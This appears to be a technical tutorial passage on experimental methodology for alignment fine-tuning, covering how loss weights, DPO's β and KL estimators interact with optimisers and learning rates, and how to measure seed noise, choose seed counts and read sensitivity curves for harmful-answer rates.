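Under SGD, multiplying the entire loss L by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate η by c, because the step is η·c·∇L in both cases. Doubling the loss and halving the learning rate therefore reproduces the same run, apart from rounding.

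The optimiser Adam works differently. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and takes a step of η·m/(√v + ε). The constant ε (epsilon), usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by c multiplies both m and √v by c, so the step becomes

η·c·m / (c·√v + ε) = η·m / (√v + ε/c)

A constant c that multiplies the whole loss cancels out of Adam's update unless c is so small that ε/c is comparable with √v. The same is true of AdamW, which adds a separate rule for shrinking the parameters.

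In DPO, β takes the place of c, but Adam cancels only the β that multiplies σ(−βΔ), not the one inside it. Kruzhilov estimates that for Qwen3-4B on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, Adam's ε would halve the first steps at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. Researchers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.2, where ε makes practically no difference. Consistent with this estimate, in AdamW runs on UltraFeedback the model stayed near the reference model when β was 10⁻⁶ or less and clearly learned when β was 0.001.

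Gradient clipping can bring back some of the dependence on the scale of the loss. Many training programs cap the norm of the gradient before they pass it to the optimiser, and scaling up the loss makes the gradient reach that cap more often. A paper that makes a claim about β therefore needs to report the optimiser, the learning rate and the clipping threshold. It also needs to state the exact loss. For example, IPO, a relative of DPO, uses the squared loss (Δ − 1/(2β))², whose gradient with respect to Δ is −1/β at the start of training, so lowering β makes the first updates larger.

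### Why the loss can't rank values of β

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product, so a model trained at β = 0.01 has the same loss as one trained at β = 0.02 with half the margin.

Kruzhilov created this situation by training Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with two pairs of β and learning rate that have the same product. The results below are means over four seeds after six passes through the data. The win rate is the length-corrected one from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer.

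| | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Win rate (%) | 48.6 | 62.4 |

The losses are practically equal, but one model moved about three times as far in KL and did almost 14 points worse. Losses don't always match this closely, and on HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, the validation losses of a similar pair of runs differed by up to 0.03.

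Choosing the β with the lowest validation loss is unsafe because β changes the loss even when the model stays the same. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches log 2 however well the model ranks the responses. Kruzhilov instead scores every run with β set to 1, whatever value it trained with, using −log σ of the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. Additive losses have the same problem. If L_aux is positive, L_task + λ·L_aux rises with λ for a fixed model, so teams should compare the unweighted terms.

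### Additive and mixed forms

Changing the weight in a two-term loss changes the balance between the terms and often the total size of the loss. The mixed form is the additive form divided by 1 + λ, so at λ = 9, or α = 0.9, the two forms have the same balance and the same minimum, but the mixed form's gradient is ten times smaller. Under SGD at a fixed learning rate, high values of α may therefore slow learning of the task, while high values of λ may make training unstable because the total gradient has grown, and teams sweeping either one could report that high weights hurt.

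Adam removes most of this difference, since dividing the whole loss by 1 + λ hardly changes its steps. But it creates another problem for the additive form because it normalises the combined gradient, so the task term gets a smaller share of each step as the auxiliary term grows. If the two unweighted gradients on a parameter are equal and steady, Adam's step is about η whatever the weight, and the task contributes 1/(1 + λ) of it, which is half at λ = 1 and a tenth at λ = 9. Raising λ then slows task learning much as a lower learning rate would. The tax team should therefore also run λ = 0 at lower learning rates and see whether harmful answers fall as much for the same drop in task accuracy.

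### When the terms differ in size

The same λ can also affect training very differently depending on the term it multiplies, which can distort comparisons between losses. In an example from outside alignment, *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (Shitara and Ochiai, 2026) trained a model to transcribe continuous signing from video. The paper added an auxiliary loss for identifying the sign in each frame and tried three versions of it: ordinary cross-entropy and two alternatives, GCE and SCE, designed to tolerate wrong labels. All three had a weight of 25, which the paper took from a different term in an existing method.

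Cross-entropy appeared to be harmful and the alternatives helpful. But when the model is still guessing evenly among 1,296 signs, the gradient on the correct answer is 0.999 for cross-entropy, 0.100 for SCE and 0.0066 for GCE. At the same weight, cross-entropy therefore pulled about 10 times as hard as SCE and 150 times as hard as GCE. Shitara and Ochiai then lowered the weight on cross-entropy to match each alternative's initial pull:

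| Auxiliary loss | Weight | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 25 | 26.7 |
| GCE | 25 | 23.9 |
| Cross-entropy, matched to GCE | 0.166 | 24.8 |
| SCE | 25 | 23.0 |
| Cross-entropy, matched to SCE | 2.508 | 23.4 |

Matching cut GCE's advantage from 2.8 points to 0.9 and SCE's from 3.7 to 0.4, so scaling down cross-entropy was enough to get most of the apparent benefit of the alternative losses. Each row is a single run, and the remaining gaps are about as large as the variation between seeds. The matching also holds only at the start, because the ratio between the cross-entropy and GCE gradients falls from 150 to 1.6 as the model becomes more confident in the correct sign.

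A simpler source of mismatch is the choice between summing and averaging over tokens. If a response has 200 tokens with an average KL of 0.01 each, the summed KL is 2 and the averaged KL is 0.01. For responses of that length, a coefficient of 0.1 on the summed KL has the same strength as a coefficient of 20 on the averaged KL.

Teams can detect these problems by logging the unweighted value of each term, the gradient norm of each weighted term, and the model's KL from the reference on a fixed set of prompts. Measuring the gradient norms separately takes an extra backward pass per term, so doing it every hundred steps or so is a reasonable compromise. One reading at the start isn't enough for a KL penalty, because its expected gradient is zero while the model still equals the reference. With Adam, it also helps to log the size of the parameter update, because the gradient norm doesn't determine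 it.

The log should also include the definition of "gradient norm". Kruzhilov recorded the average absolute gradient per parameter in some runs and the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) in others. For a model with 33 million trainable parameters, the two differed by a factor of about 16,000. Either works for comparing runs if all the runs use the same one.

### KL estimators and where the penalty goes

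Two teams can use the same KL coefficient and still apply different penalties. The exact KL divergence is an average over every possible response, which is far too many to compute, so training programs estimate it from the responses that the model samples. Two estimators are common. With r = π_ref/π, the reference model's probability of a token divided by the trained model's, they are

K1 = −log r

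K3 = r − 1 − log r

Both give the correct KL on average, and K3 has less scatter. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, where it counts as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined the four combinations. The correct gradient of the average of an estimator k has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k·∇log π]

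The first part of the gradient arises because changing the model changes the estimate for a given response, and the second because it changes which responses the model samples. Putting the estimate in the loss keeps only the first part, and putting it in the reward keeps only the second. For K1, the first part is zero on average, so K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while K1 in the loss does not push the model in any consistent direction.

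A model with a two-token vocabulary shows how much the combinations can differ. Suppose the reference model gives token A a probability of 0.3 and the trained model gives it 0.9. Both estimators then average 0.79, the true KL. The table shows the slope of the penalty with respect to the probability of A, according to each combination. A positive slope pulls the model back towards the reference.

| Combination | Slope | Effect |
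|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 3.04 | The correct pull |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | No pull on average |
| K3 in the reward | −3.62 | A push away from the reference |
| K3 in the loss | 6.67 | More than twice the correct pull |

If the trained model gives A a probability of 0.6 instead, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both have a slope of 1.25. The ratio of the two slopes therefore changes as the model changes, so no single factor converts one team's coefficient into the other's.

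Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. K1 in the loss should have behaved like no penalty, but Llama became unstable at every coefficient except 0.1, and Qwen became unstable at 1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term adds noise to the updates even though its average gradient is zero. A researcher who swept this coefficient might see the results change and wrongly attribute the change to keeping the model close to the reference.

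Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, and in both cases smaller coefficients gave higher accuracy. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen scored higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, by a relative 6 per cent on mathematics tests and 19 per cent on college science tests. Llama's relative gains were 16 and 4 per cent. Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage of K1 in the reward to its correct gradient. The strength of the penalty may also contribute, because K3 in the loss pulls the model back harder once it has moved far from the reference, so the same coefficient may have restrained the two runs by different amounts. Comparing the runs at equal KL would help separate the two explanations.

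This affects anyone who reuses a published coefficient. InstructGPT puts K1 in the reward, whereas GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. In asynchronous training, an older copy of the model generates the responses, which makes all four gradients incorrect to some degree. A paper that reports β should also report the estimator, whether it is in the reward or the loss, and whether the responses came from the current model.

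### Safety data adds training steps

Setting a weight through the proportions of the data also changes the length of training. Adding 2,700 safety examples to a set of 5,400, the largest share that Kaczér and colleagues tried, lengthens one pass through the data from 108 steps to 162 with batches of 50. If the learning rate decays over the whole run, the extra steps slow the decay, so the model trains on many of the original examples at a different learning rate.

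Holding the number of steps at 108 doesn't solve the problem, because the model then sees only two thirds as many of the original examples. A team can't hold both the steps and the passes constant while it changes the mixture, but it can run one version with the same number of passes and another with the same number of steps. If the safety examples help in both, the length of training probably doesn't explain the benefit. A third version, with 2,700 unrelated harmless examples in place of the safety examples, keeps the number of steps at 162 and tests whether the content of the added examples matters.

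### Retuning, normalising and comparing at equal KL

The most direct fix is to retune the learning rate at each value of the weight. The tax team picks the best learning rate at each λ, using the rule it wrote down in advance, and compares the results at those rates. If the difference between values of λ disappears, the difference in the original sweep probably came from the size of the updates. If it remains, the weight has an effect that changing the learning rate can't reproduce, at least within the range tested. The team should also check that the best learning rates don't all lie at the edge of that range.

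Normalising the loss makes a sweep easier to interpret because it removes part of the confound without extra runs. In DPO, Kruzhilov recommends dividing the loss by β, which changes the gradient to −σ(−βΔ) without moving the minimum. With a stopping tolerance below ½, the final margin becomes (1/β)·log((1−τ)/τ), which falls steadily as β rises, and there is no range of β in which the model fails to move. Under SGD, dividing by β is equivalent to scaling the learning rate by 1/β, so it shouldn't produce better models than a well-tuned standard run. Kruzhilov compared the two versions at equivalent learning rates with eight pairs of seeds and found no significant difference.

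When a loss has several terms, a team can average each term over tokens and divide it by its typical gradient norm. For a KL penalty, that norm must be measured partway through training because it is zero at the start. The sign-language experiment shows that terms that match at one point in training can diverge later, which limits this approach.

The third remedy is to compare runs at equal KL. The tax team saves checkpoints throughout training and plots the harmful-answer rate against the KL reached, with one curve per λ. Suppose the run at λ = 0.1 ends at a KL of 0.05 per token with 8 per cent harmful answers. If the unpenalised run also had about 8 per cent when it passed 0.05, the penalty probably worked by limiting how far the model moved, and stopping early might work just as well. If the unpenalised run had 20 per cent at that point, the penalty also changed the direction the model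 moved.

Comparing runs at equal KL requires the same prompts, estimator and direction of KL for every run, and enough samples to measure small values. One of Kruzhilov's runs had an estimated KL of −0.0033, which reflects sampling noise near the reference, since a true KL can't be negative. Comparing at equal KL is also a narrower test than retuning, because it removes the benefit of keeping the model close to the reference, which may be the penalty's whole purpose. Researchers need the comparison at equal KL to explain why the penalty works, but developers choosing a recipe need the retuned one.

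### Tuning β first and the learning rate second

A full grid takes many runs, so researchers often tune one hyperparameter at a time. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe such a search. Their method trains a model on preference data once, then uses the result as the reference model for training the original model again. For DPO, they first tried seven values of β, from 0.005 to 1, at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷. They then tried four other learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, with the two best values of β. This takes 15 runs, while testing every combination would take 35.

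The search can miss a β that does poorly at the first learning rate and well at another. These invented win rates show how:

| β | Learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 53 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 52 | 51 |

The first stage keeps β = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The second stage reaches 54 per cent at β = 0.05 but omits the best combination, β = 0.01 at the higher learning rate. Keeping two settings instead of one reduces the risk of missing the best combination, but doesn't prevent it in this case.

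Pan and colleagues did not run the full grid, so we can't tell from their results whether they missed a better combination, but their final settings give reason for concern. They ranked the values of β or its counterparts at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷, then chose a different learning rate for 13 of the 16 combinations of model and method. For nine of the 16 they chose 10⁻⁶, the highest learning rate they tried, so a higher one might have done better. For ordinary DPO, two of the four chosen values of β are 0.005, the lowest in the range.

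The two-stage search is a sensible way to save runs for the researchers' main purpose, which was to give each method a reasonable amount of tuning. It is weaker support for their remark that Pre-DPO generally requires a larger β than DPO, because that claim is about the weight itself and rests on a ranking made at one learning rate. A third stage would test the claim with few extra runs. If the second stage settles on a new learning rate, the researchers can repeat all seven values of β there. They already have results for two of them, so this takes five more runs, bringing the total to 20. If the same β performs best again, the ranking has held at two learning rates. If a different β performs best, β and the learning rate interact, and the researchers need to tune them together before they say which β is best.

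## How to measure run-to-run noise and choose the number of seeds

Retuning the learning rate makes a comparison between two weights fair, but the results can still differ by luck. Suppose the tax team trains one model at λ = 0 and one at λ = 0.1 and finds harmful-answer rates of 20 and 12 per cent. Before crediting the penalty, the team needs to know how often two runs of the same setting come out 8 points apart. The team can't learn this from one run per setting. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that single runs are nevertheless the norm in research on the safety of fine-tuned models because of the cost.

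### Four sources of noise

Chance affects a measured harmful-answer rate at four points:

| Source | What varies | What reduces the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The order of the data, the starting values of new parameters, the responses sampled in reinforcement learning | More training runs |
| Choice of prompts | Which 500 prompts the team tests | More prompts, and the same prompts at every setting |
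| Answer sampling | Which answer the model gives to a prompt | More answers per prompt, or more prompts |
| Judge | Which answers the judge labels harmful | One fixed version of the judge, checked against human labels |

Sampling a new answer can reverse the result on a single prompt. Fraser and colleagues asked the same fine-tuned model twice for a cruel message about Chinese and Asian students. It refused and criticised the user the first time, but wrote xenophobic abuse the second time.

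Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this noise from the choice of prompts. If x_i is the model's average score on prompt i over many answers, and σ_i² is the variance of its scores on that prompt, the variance of the mean score over n prompts is

[ Var(x) + average of σ_i² ] / n

Var(x) measures how much the prompts differ in difficulty, and the second term is the variance from sampling answers. Taking K answers per prompt divides the second term by K and doesn't change the first. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, taking two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and taking more can cut it by at most two thirds.

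Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to remove sampling noise. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can make results vary more from prompt to prompt. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models were on average more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, so a team that tests at zero may underestimate the harm its users will see.

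The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the tax team wrote 50 prompts and paraphrased each one ten times, the resulting 500 prompts would give much less information than 500 separate ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error.

The judge's random mistakes partly average out, but more seeds won't reveal the mistakes it makes every time. Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. True harmful-answer rates of 20 and 12 per cent would then be measured as 22 and 15.2 per cent, shrinking the difference from 8 points to 6.8.

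A judge can also make different mistakes at different settings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used a language model to judge the grammar of Greek answers before and after fine-tuning. A bug put a stray marker in front of one fine-tuned model's answers, which made the judge fail them. Fixing the bug turned an apparent loss into a gain, from 32 correct answers out of 57 to 40 out of 58.

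### Why an error bar over prompts leaves out the training run

The usual error bar for a rate p measured on n prompts, √(p(1−p)/n), estimates how much one trained model's score would change with a different set of prompts. Because it uses results from only that model, it doesn't measure how much models trained with the same recipe differ.

Changing only the seed can shift a model's test score by several points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same recipe three times to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. The runs differed only in the seed, which set the starting values of the added matrices and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test.

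Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points for a test of this size, which gives a range of 72.8 to 79.6 for the first run and 65.3 to 72.1 for the second. The ranges don't overlap, so someone who thought the runs used different recipes would have reported a clear difference. All three models answered the same questions, and each always chose its most likely next token, so the difference came from training.

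Comparing two models prompt by prompt makes the error bar even narrower. Some prompts are likely to draw harmful answers from both models, and Miller recommends using this overlap through the formula

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·r·SE_A·SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. For the tax team's rates of 20 and 12 per cent on 500 prompts, the separate standard errors are 1.8 and 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference is 2.3 points without pairing and 1.6 with it, if r is 0.5. The 8-point gap is then almost five standard errors wide, which looks conclusive.

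The comparison is conclusive about these two models, but a claim about λ concerns what training with the penalty tends to produce. Suppose the rate has a run-to-run standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two runs of the same setting then has a standard deviation of 4·√2, or 5.7 points, and a gap of 8 points or more turns up about one time in six. The team therefore needs to repeat the training to support a claim about λ.

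### What repeated runs have shown

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test. The harmfulness score was the share of requests that a model fulfilled, according to an automatic judge. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds.

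The answers in that case seem to have been sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so the range mixes seed noise with sampling noise. Sampling probably explains only part of the range, because with 440 prompts it contributes a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five results with that much scatter would typically span less than 5 points. This was the widest range among at least 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, so the typical spread must be smaller. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, and seed noise doesn't change that conclusion, but it would matter for a loss weight that changed the score by 3 or 4 points.

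The three Greek runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. That range was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change Kirouane and Petrocheilos had tested, and the repeat runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one effect of 6.9 points, from a second phase of training, because it was based on 15 separately trained models. An effect smaller than the range between seeds can therefore be real, but it takes many runs to establish.

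The noise also varied by outcome measure. Across the same three seeds, the model consistently reasoned in Greek, and the median length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The tax team therefore needs separate noise estimates for the harmful-answer rate and task accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who work for a company, studied one recipe on one model, so the 4.4-point figure may not apply elsewhere.

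Repeat runs are possible even in expensive experiments. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* based its 0.02 margin of error on fitted ceilings on three full-length runs of its complete recipe, ScaleRL. Each point on the fitted curves averages 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, so answer sampling probably accounts for little of the variation. The margin of error on the difference between two single runs is about ±0.03. The three runs used a stable recipe, and less stable variants may vary more.

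*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) compared sources of noise on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment classification, by varying one source at a time, with 200 runs for each. Resampling the data produced the most variance, largely because a limited test set measures performance imprecisely. Changing the networks' starting values usually produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data or repeating the hyperparameter search.

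Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources as possible at once. If every run shares some arbitrary choice, such as one split of the data, the runs' errors are correlated. The variance of the mean of k runs is then

V/k + ((k−1)/k)·ρ·V

where V is the variance of one run and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between runs. As k grows, this approaches ρV instead of zero. At ρ = 0.5, any number of runs is worth no more than two independent ones. Randomising only the starting values ran into this limit on their tasks, and randomising everything except the hyperparameter search came much closer to the ideal at a fifty-first of the cost.

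Their networks were small by current standards, so the sources may rank differently for a fine-tuned chat model. The point about correlation doesn't depend on size. The tax team should let each seed change the data order, the starting values and, if it has enough examples, which ones it trains on. All the runs at a given λ also share the learning rate the team tuned there, which is another arbitrary choice. Repeating the search for every seed would take too much compute, but the team can check whether its conclusion changes at the second-best learning rate.

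### How many seeds a comparison needs

A power calculation gives the number of seeds needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Let σ be the run-to-run standard deviation, δ (delta) the true difference between two settings, and n the number of seeds at each setting. The difference between the two means has a standard error of σ·√(2/n). A test at the 5 per cent level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap scatters around δ, and it exceeds the threshold 80 per cent of the time if δ is 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. This gives

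δ = (1.96 + 0.84)·σ·√(2/n)

n = 2·(2.80)²·σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7·σ²/δ²

For 90 per cent power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the multiplier becomes 21. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this multiplier and found they would need about 11 seeds per setting to confirm an effect of 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They could not run that many seeds in either case.

The formula treats σ as known. In practice the team estimates it from the same runs, and the t-distribution allows for the extra uncertainty by raising the threshold above 1.96. With σ = 4 points and 80 per cent power, the tax team needs these numbers of seeds at each setting:

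| Difference to detect (points) | Formula | With the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | about 11 |
| 2.5 | 40 | about 41 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed, so the smallest difference of interest largely determines how many runs the experiment takes. The correction for the t-distribution is small in absolute terms but matters most in the first row. After this correction, three seeds per setting give only a little over a 60 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

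Many papers use only three seeds per setting. For the tax team, whose runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of a difference is then 4·√(2/3), or 3.3 points. Six runs in two groups leave four degrees of freedom, so the t multiplier is 2.78 and the 95 per cent interval is about ±9 points. An observed fall of 8 points would be compatible with anything from a fall of 17 to a rise of 1. The interval is also too wide to support a claim of no effect, which requires an equivalence test.

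Testing more prompts only slightly reduces the number of seeds needed. At a harmful-answer rate of 20 per cent, answer sampling over 500 prompts contributes a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points, which is already included in the observed standard deviation of 4 points. Because variances add, even unlimited prompts would only reduce the total to √(16 − 3.2), or 3.6 points. The number of seeds needed per setting to detect a 5-point difference would then fall from 10 to 8. Doubling the prompts to 1,000 would save about one seed per setting.

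The choice of test matters when there are few seeds. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, trained the same algorithm on a simulated running task in two groups of five seeds each. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, found a significant difference between them (p = 0.031). A 5 per cent test should make this mistake one time in 20. To measure the actual rate, they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups. With five runs in each group, Welch's test was wrong slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing from the observed results, was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, because so small a sample represents the full range of outcomes poorly.

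Besides testing whether the means differ significantly, Bouthillier and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that a run of one method beats a run of the other, and they use a threshold of 75 per cent. A developer can use this estimate to judge how often the penalty would help in a single run, which the significance test doesn't measure. If the tax team's results are bell-shaped with σ = 4 and the true fall is 5 points, a run with the penalty beats a run without it about 81 per cent of the time.

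### Pilots and pooled estimates

The simplest way to estimate σ for the formula is to run one setting several times before the main sweep. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs for this pilot, because small pilots underestimate σ on average and can be far off. In their example, an unlucky pilot of five runs gives an estimate 40 per cent too low. Researchers relying on that estimate would plan for seven seeds when they need 17, and their chance of detecting the difference would fall from 80 per cent to about half.

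Few teams can fine-tune a large model 20 times to measure noise. A pilot of five runs is still useful if the team accounts for the uncertainty in its estimate. If the five results have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.4 to 11.5. With three runs, it would run from 2.1 to 25. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a similar interval, from 2.3 to 27.7, for their standard deviation of 4.4 points. A sensible plan is to budget for more seeds than the formula gives and update the estimate of σ as results come in.

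The pilot's λ also matters. At λ = 1 the penalty keeps the model close to the original, so different seeds will probably give similar results, and a pilot there would make the whole sweep look more precise than it is. Similarly, when Fraser and colleagues repeated their test on unchanged models, the scores generally varied less than the fine-tuned models' scores did. The tax team should run its pilot at λ = 0, where training runs can diverge most, and add a few seeds at a working value if it can.

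Once the main sweep is under way, the team can combine the scatter from all its settings into a pooled variance:

s_p² = Σ (n_j − 1)·s_j² / Σ (n_j − 1)

where n_j is the number of seeds at setting j and s_j is their standard deviation. Three seeds at each of the six values of λ give 12 degrees of freedom instead of four. If the pooled standard deviation is 4, the interval on a difference between two settings narrows from ±9.1 to ±7.1 points without any extra runs. The interval for σ itself becomes 2.9 to 6.6. Pooling assumes that the settings are about equally noisy, so the team should look at the separate standard deviations first and use Welch's test if they clearly differ.

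The team can also run more seeds at λ = 0 than at the other values. It compares all five positive values with λ = 0, so an unlucky result there would distort every comparison. With 60 runs in total, 20 at zero and eight at each positive value give a standard error of 1.67 points for each comparison with zero, against 1.79 with ten runs at every value. The improvement is small, and comparisons between two positive values become less precise.

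### Sharing seeds across settings

Sharing seeds means using the same set, say seeds 1 to 10, at every value of λ and comparing the results seed by seed. If some data orders lead to more harmful answers whatever the value of λ, subtracting the two results for each seed removes that part of the noise. The variance of the average difference is

2σ²·(1 − ρ)/n

where ρ is now the correlation between results at the two settings across seeds. At ρ = 0.5, the formula halves the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference, from 10 to 5. The t-distribution raises this to about 7, compared with 11 for unpaired runs.

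The benefit of sharing seeds depends entirely on ρ. Sharing should help most when two runs see the same examples in the same order and differ only slightly in λ. It may do little in reinforcement learning, where a small early difference changes the responses the model generates and therefore everything it trains on afterwards. It also fails if the two programs use their random numbers differently. For example, if switching on a loss term uses one extra random number, the same seed may produce a different data order from then on.

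Pairing leaves fewer degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier most in small experiments. With three shared seeds, it rises from 2.78 to 4.30, so pairing gives a narrower interval only if ρ is above about 0.6. The team can't estimate ρ reliably from three pairs, so it should decide before seeing the results whether to pair. With ten or more seeds, the multiplier rises only slightly, and sharing seeds is usually worthwhile.

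### Late checkpoints as a cheap proxy

A team that can do only one run per setting can at least test the last few checkpoints of each run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined how well the spread in scores among late checkpoints reflects other kinds of noise. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting values and ten with different data orders, and tested them on a range of benchmarks.

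Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs. The R², the share of the variation between benchmarks that a straight line accounts for, was 0.82 for noise from starting values, 0.86 for noise from data order, and 0.95 for fluctuations over a whole training run.

These strong correlations come from pretraining and from tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, so they don't establish that the proxy works for the harmful-answer rate of a fine-tuned model. They show that benchmarks with noisier checkpoints tend to have noisier runs, but not that the two standard deviations are equal, so a checkpoint spread of 1.5 points doesn't mean that σ is 1.5. In fine-tuning, the learning rate often falls almost to zero by the end, so the last checkpoints may be nearly identical even if the runs differ a lot.

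The tax team could calibrate the proxy by running five seeds at λ = 0 and comparing the spread across seeds with the spread across late checkpoints within each run. If the spread across seeds is three times as large, the team can use that ratio as a rough guide at other settings. Five checkpoints are too few for a precise estimate. Heineman and colleagues found that, on most of the benchmarks, estimates from five checkpoints came within 20 per cent of the 30-checkpoint value only about half the time or less, while estimates from 20 checkpoints usually did.

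A larger test can have more checkpoint noise than a smaller one. During training, scores on a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a school science test, fluctuated less than scores on an automatically generated test with 30,000 questions. If two measures of harmfulness are equally relevant, the team can use late checkpoints to choose the steadier measure before running more seeds. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints can remove some noise from each run, but it doesn't replace a second run.

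### When runs fall into two groups

Means and standard deviations describe runs well when the results cluster around one value. The Greek runs look different, with two scores near 76 and one at 68.7, so their mean of 73.8 is not close to any of them. The low run also failed to answer in the requested format on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the others, and scored about 20 points lower on logic questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that training fails in roughly one run in three. Three runs are too few to establish that rate, since one failure in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 90 per cent.

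A small experiment can easily miss a failure like this. If one run in ten fails, three seeds will all succeed 73 per cent of the time, and the team will report a small standard deviation. The team would need 29 seeds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Late checkpoints don't help, because those from a successful run don't show whether other seeds would fail.

A loss weight may also change how often training fails rather than shift the result of every run. Suppose that at λ = 0, seven of the tax team's ten runs have a harmful-answer rate of 15 per cent and three have 32 per cent. At λ = 0.03, all ten have a rate of 15 per cent. The mean falls by 5.1 points, from 20.1 to 15 per cent, which is just over the team's 5-point threshold. But the typical run has the same rate as before, so the penalty's effect, if it has one, is to prevent the 32 per cent outcome.

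The evidence for that effect is weaker than it looks. If λ made no difference and three of the 20 runs were going to fail regardless, all three would fall in the λ = 0 group about one time in ten. The team should plot every run as a separate point and report the number of failures at each setting. It should also look for a cause in the failed runs, such as a spike in the loss, because a lower learning rate might prevent the failures as well as the penalty does. A developer who trains several models can test them all and release a good one, but anyone who will train only once needs to know the failure rate, which is missing from a paper that reports only its best seed.

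## How to analyse effects, trends and findings of no effect

Suppose the tax team has finished its sweep, with three seeds at each of the six values of λ. Before running any test, it should plot the harmful-answer rate of every run against λ, with λ on a logarithmic axis and the runs at zero in a separate column on the left. It should plot task accuracy in a second panel, because the two outcomes can respond at different values of λ. A line through the means of the positive settings makes the shape easier to see, but it shouldn't replace the points for individual runs.

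As with the Greek fine-tuning runs, a mean can describe a result that few runs produce. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained the algorithm DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car, a simple control problem. The average final score was about −425, but the most common score was near −450 and a minority of runs reached about −250. They also caution against using the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs, when the researcher wants to know about failures too. In the earlier example where three of ten runs failed at λ = 0, the interquartile mean would discard at least two of the three failures, which were the only sign that the penalty had an effect.

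### Plateaus, slopes, peaks and cliffs

A plot of performance against one hyperparameter is a sensitivity curve, and its shape helps the researcher decide what to do next.

On a plateau, results stay about the same over a wide range of values. Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm with such a curve insensitive, since almost any value in the range will do. For a loss weight, the level of the plateau also matters. If the plateau matches the results at λ = 0, as in the LDIFS sweep by Kaczér and colleagues, the term has no visible effect and the tested weights may all be too small. If the plateau is well below the rate at λ = 0, the term works and its exact weight hardly matters.

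When the curve slopes steadily, each tenfold increase in λ changes the result by a similar amount. No value of λ then stands out as a place to stop, so the choice depends on how λ affects the other outcome.

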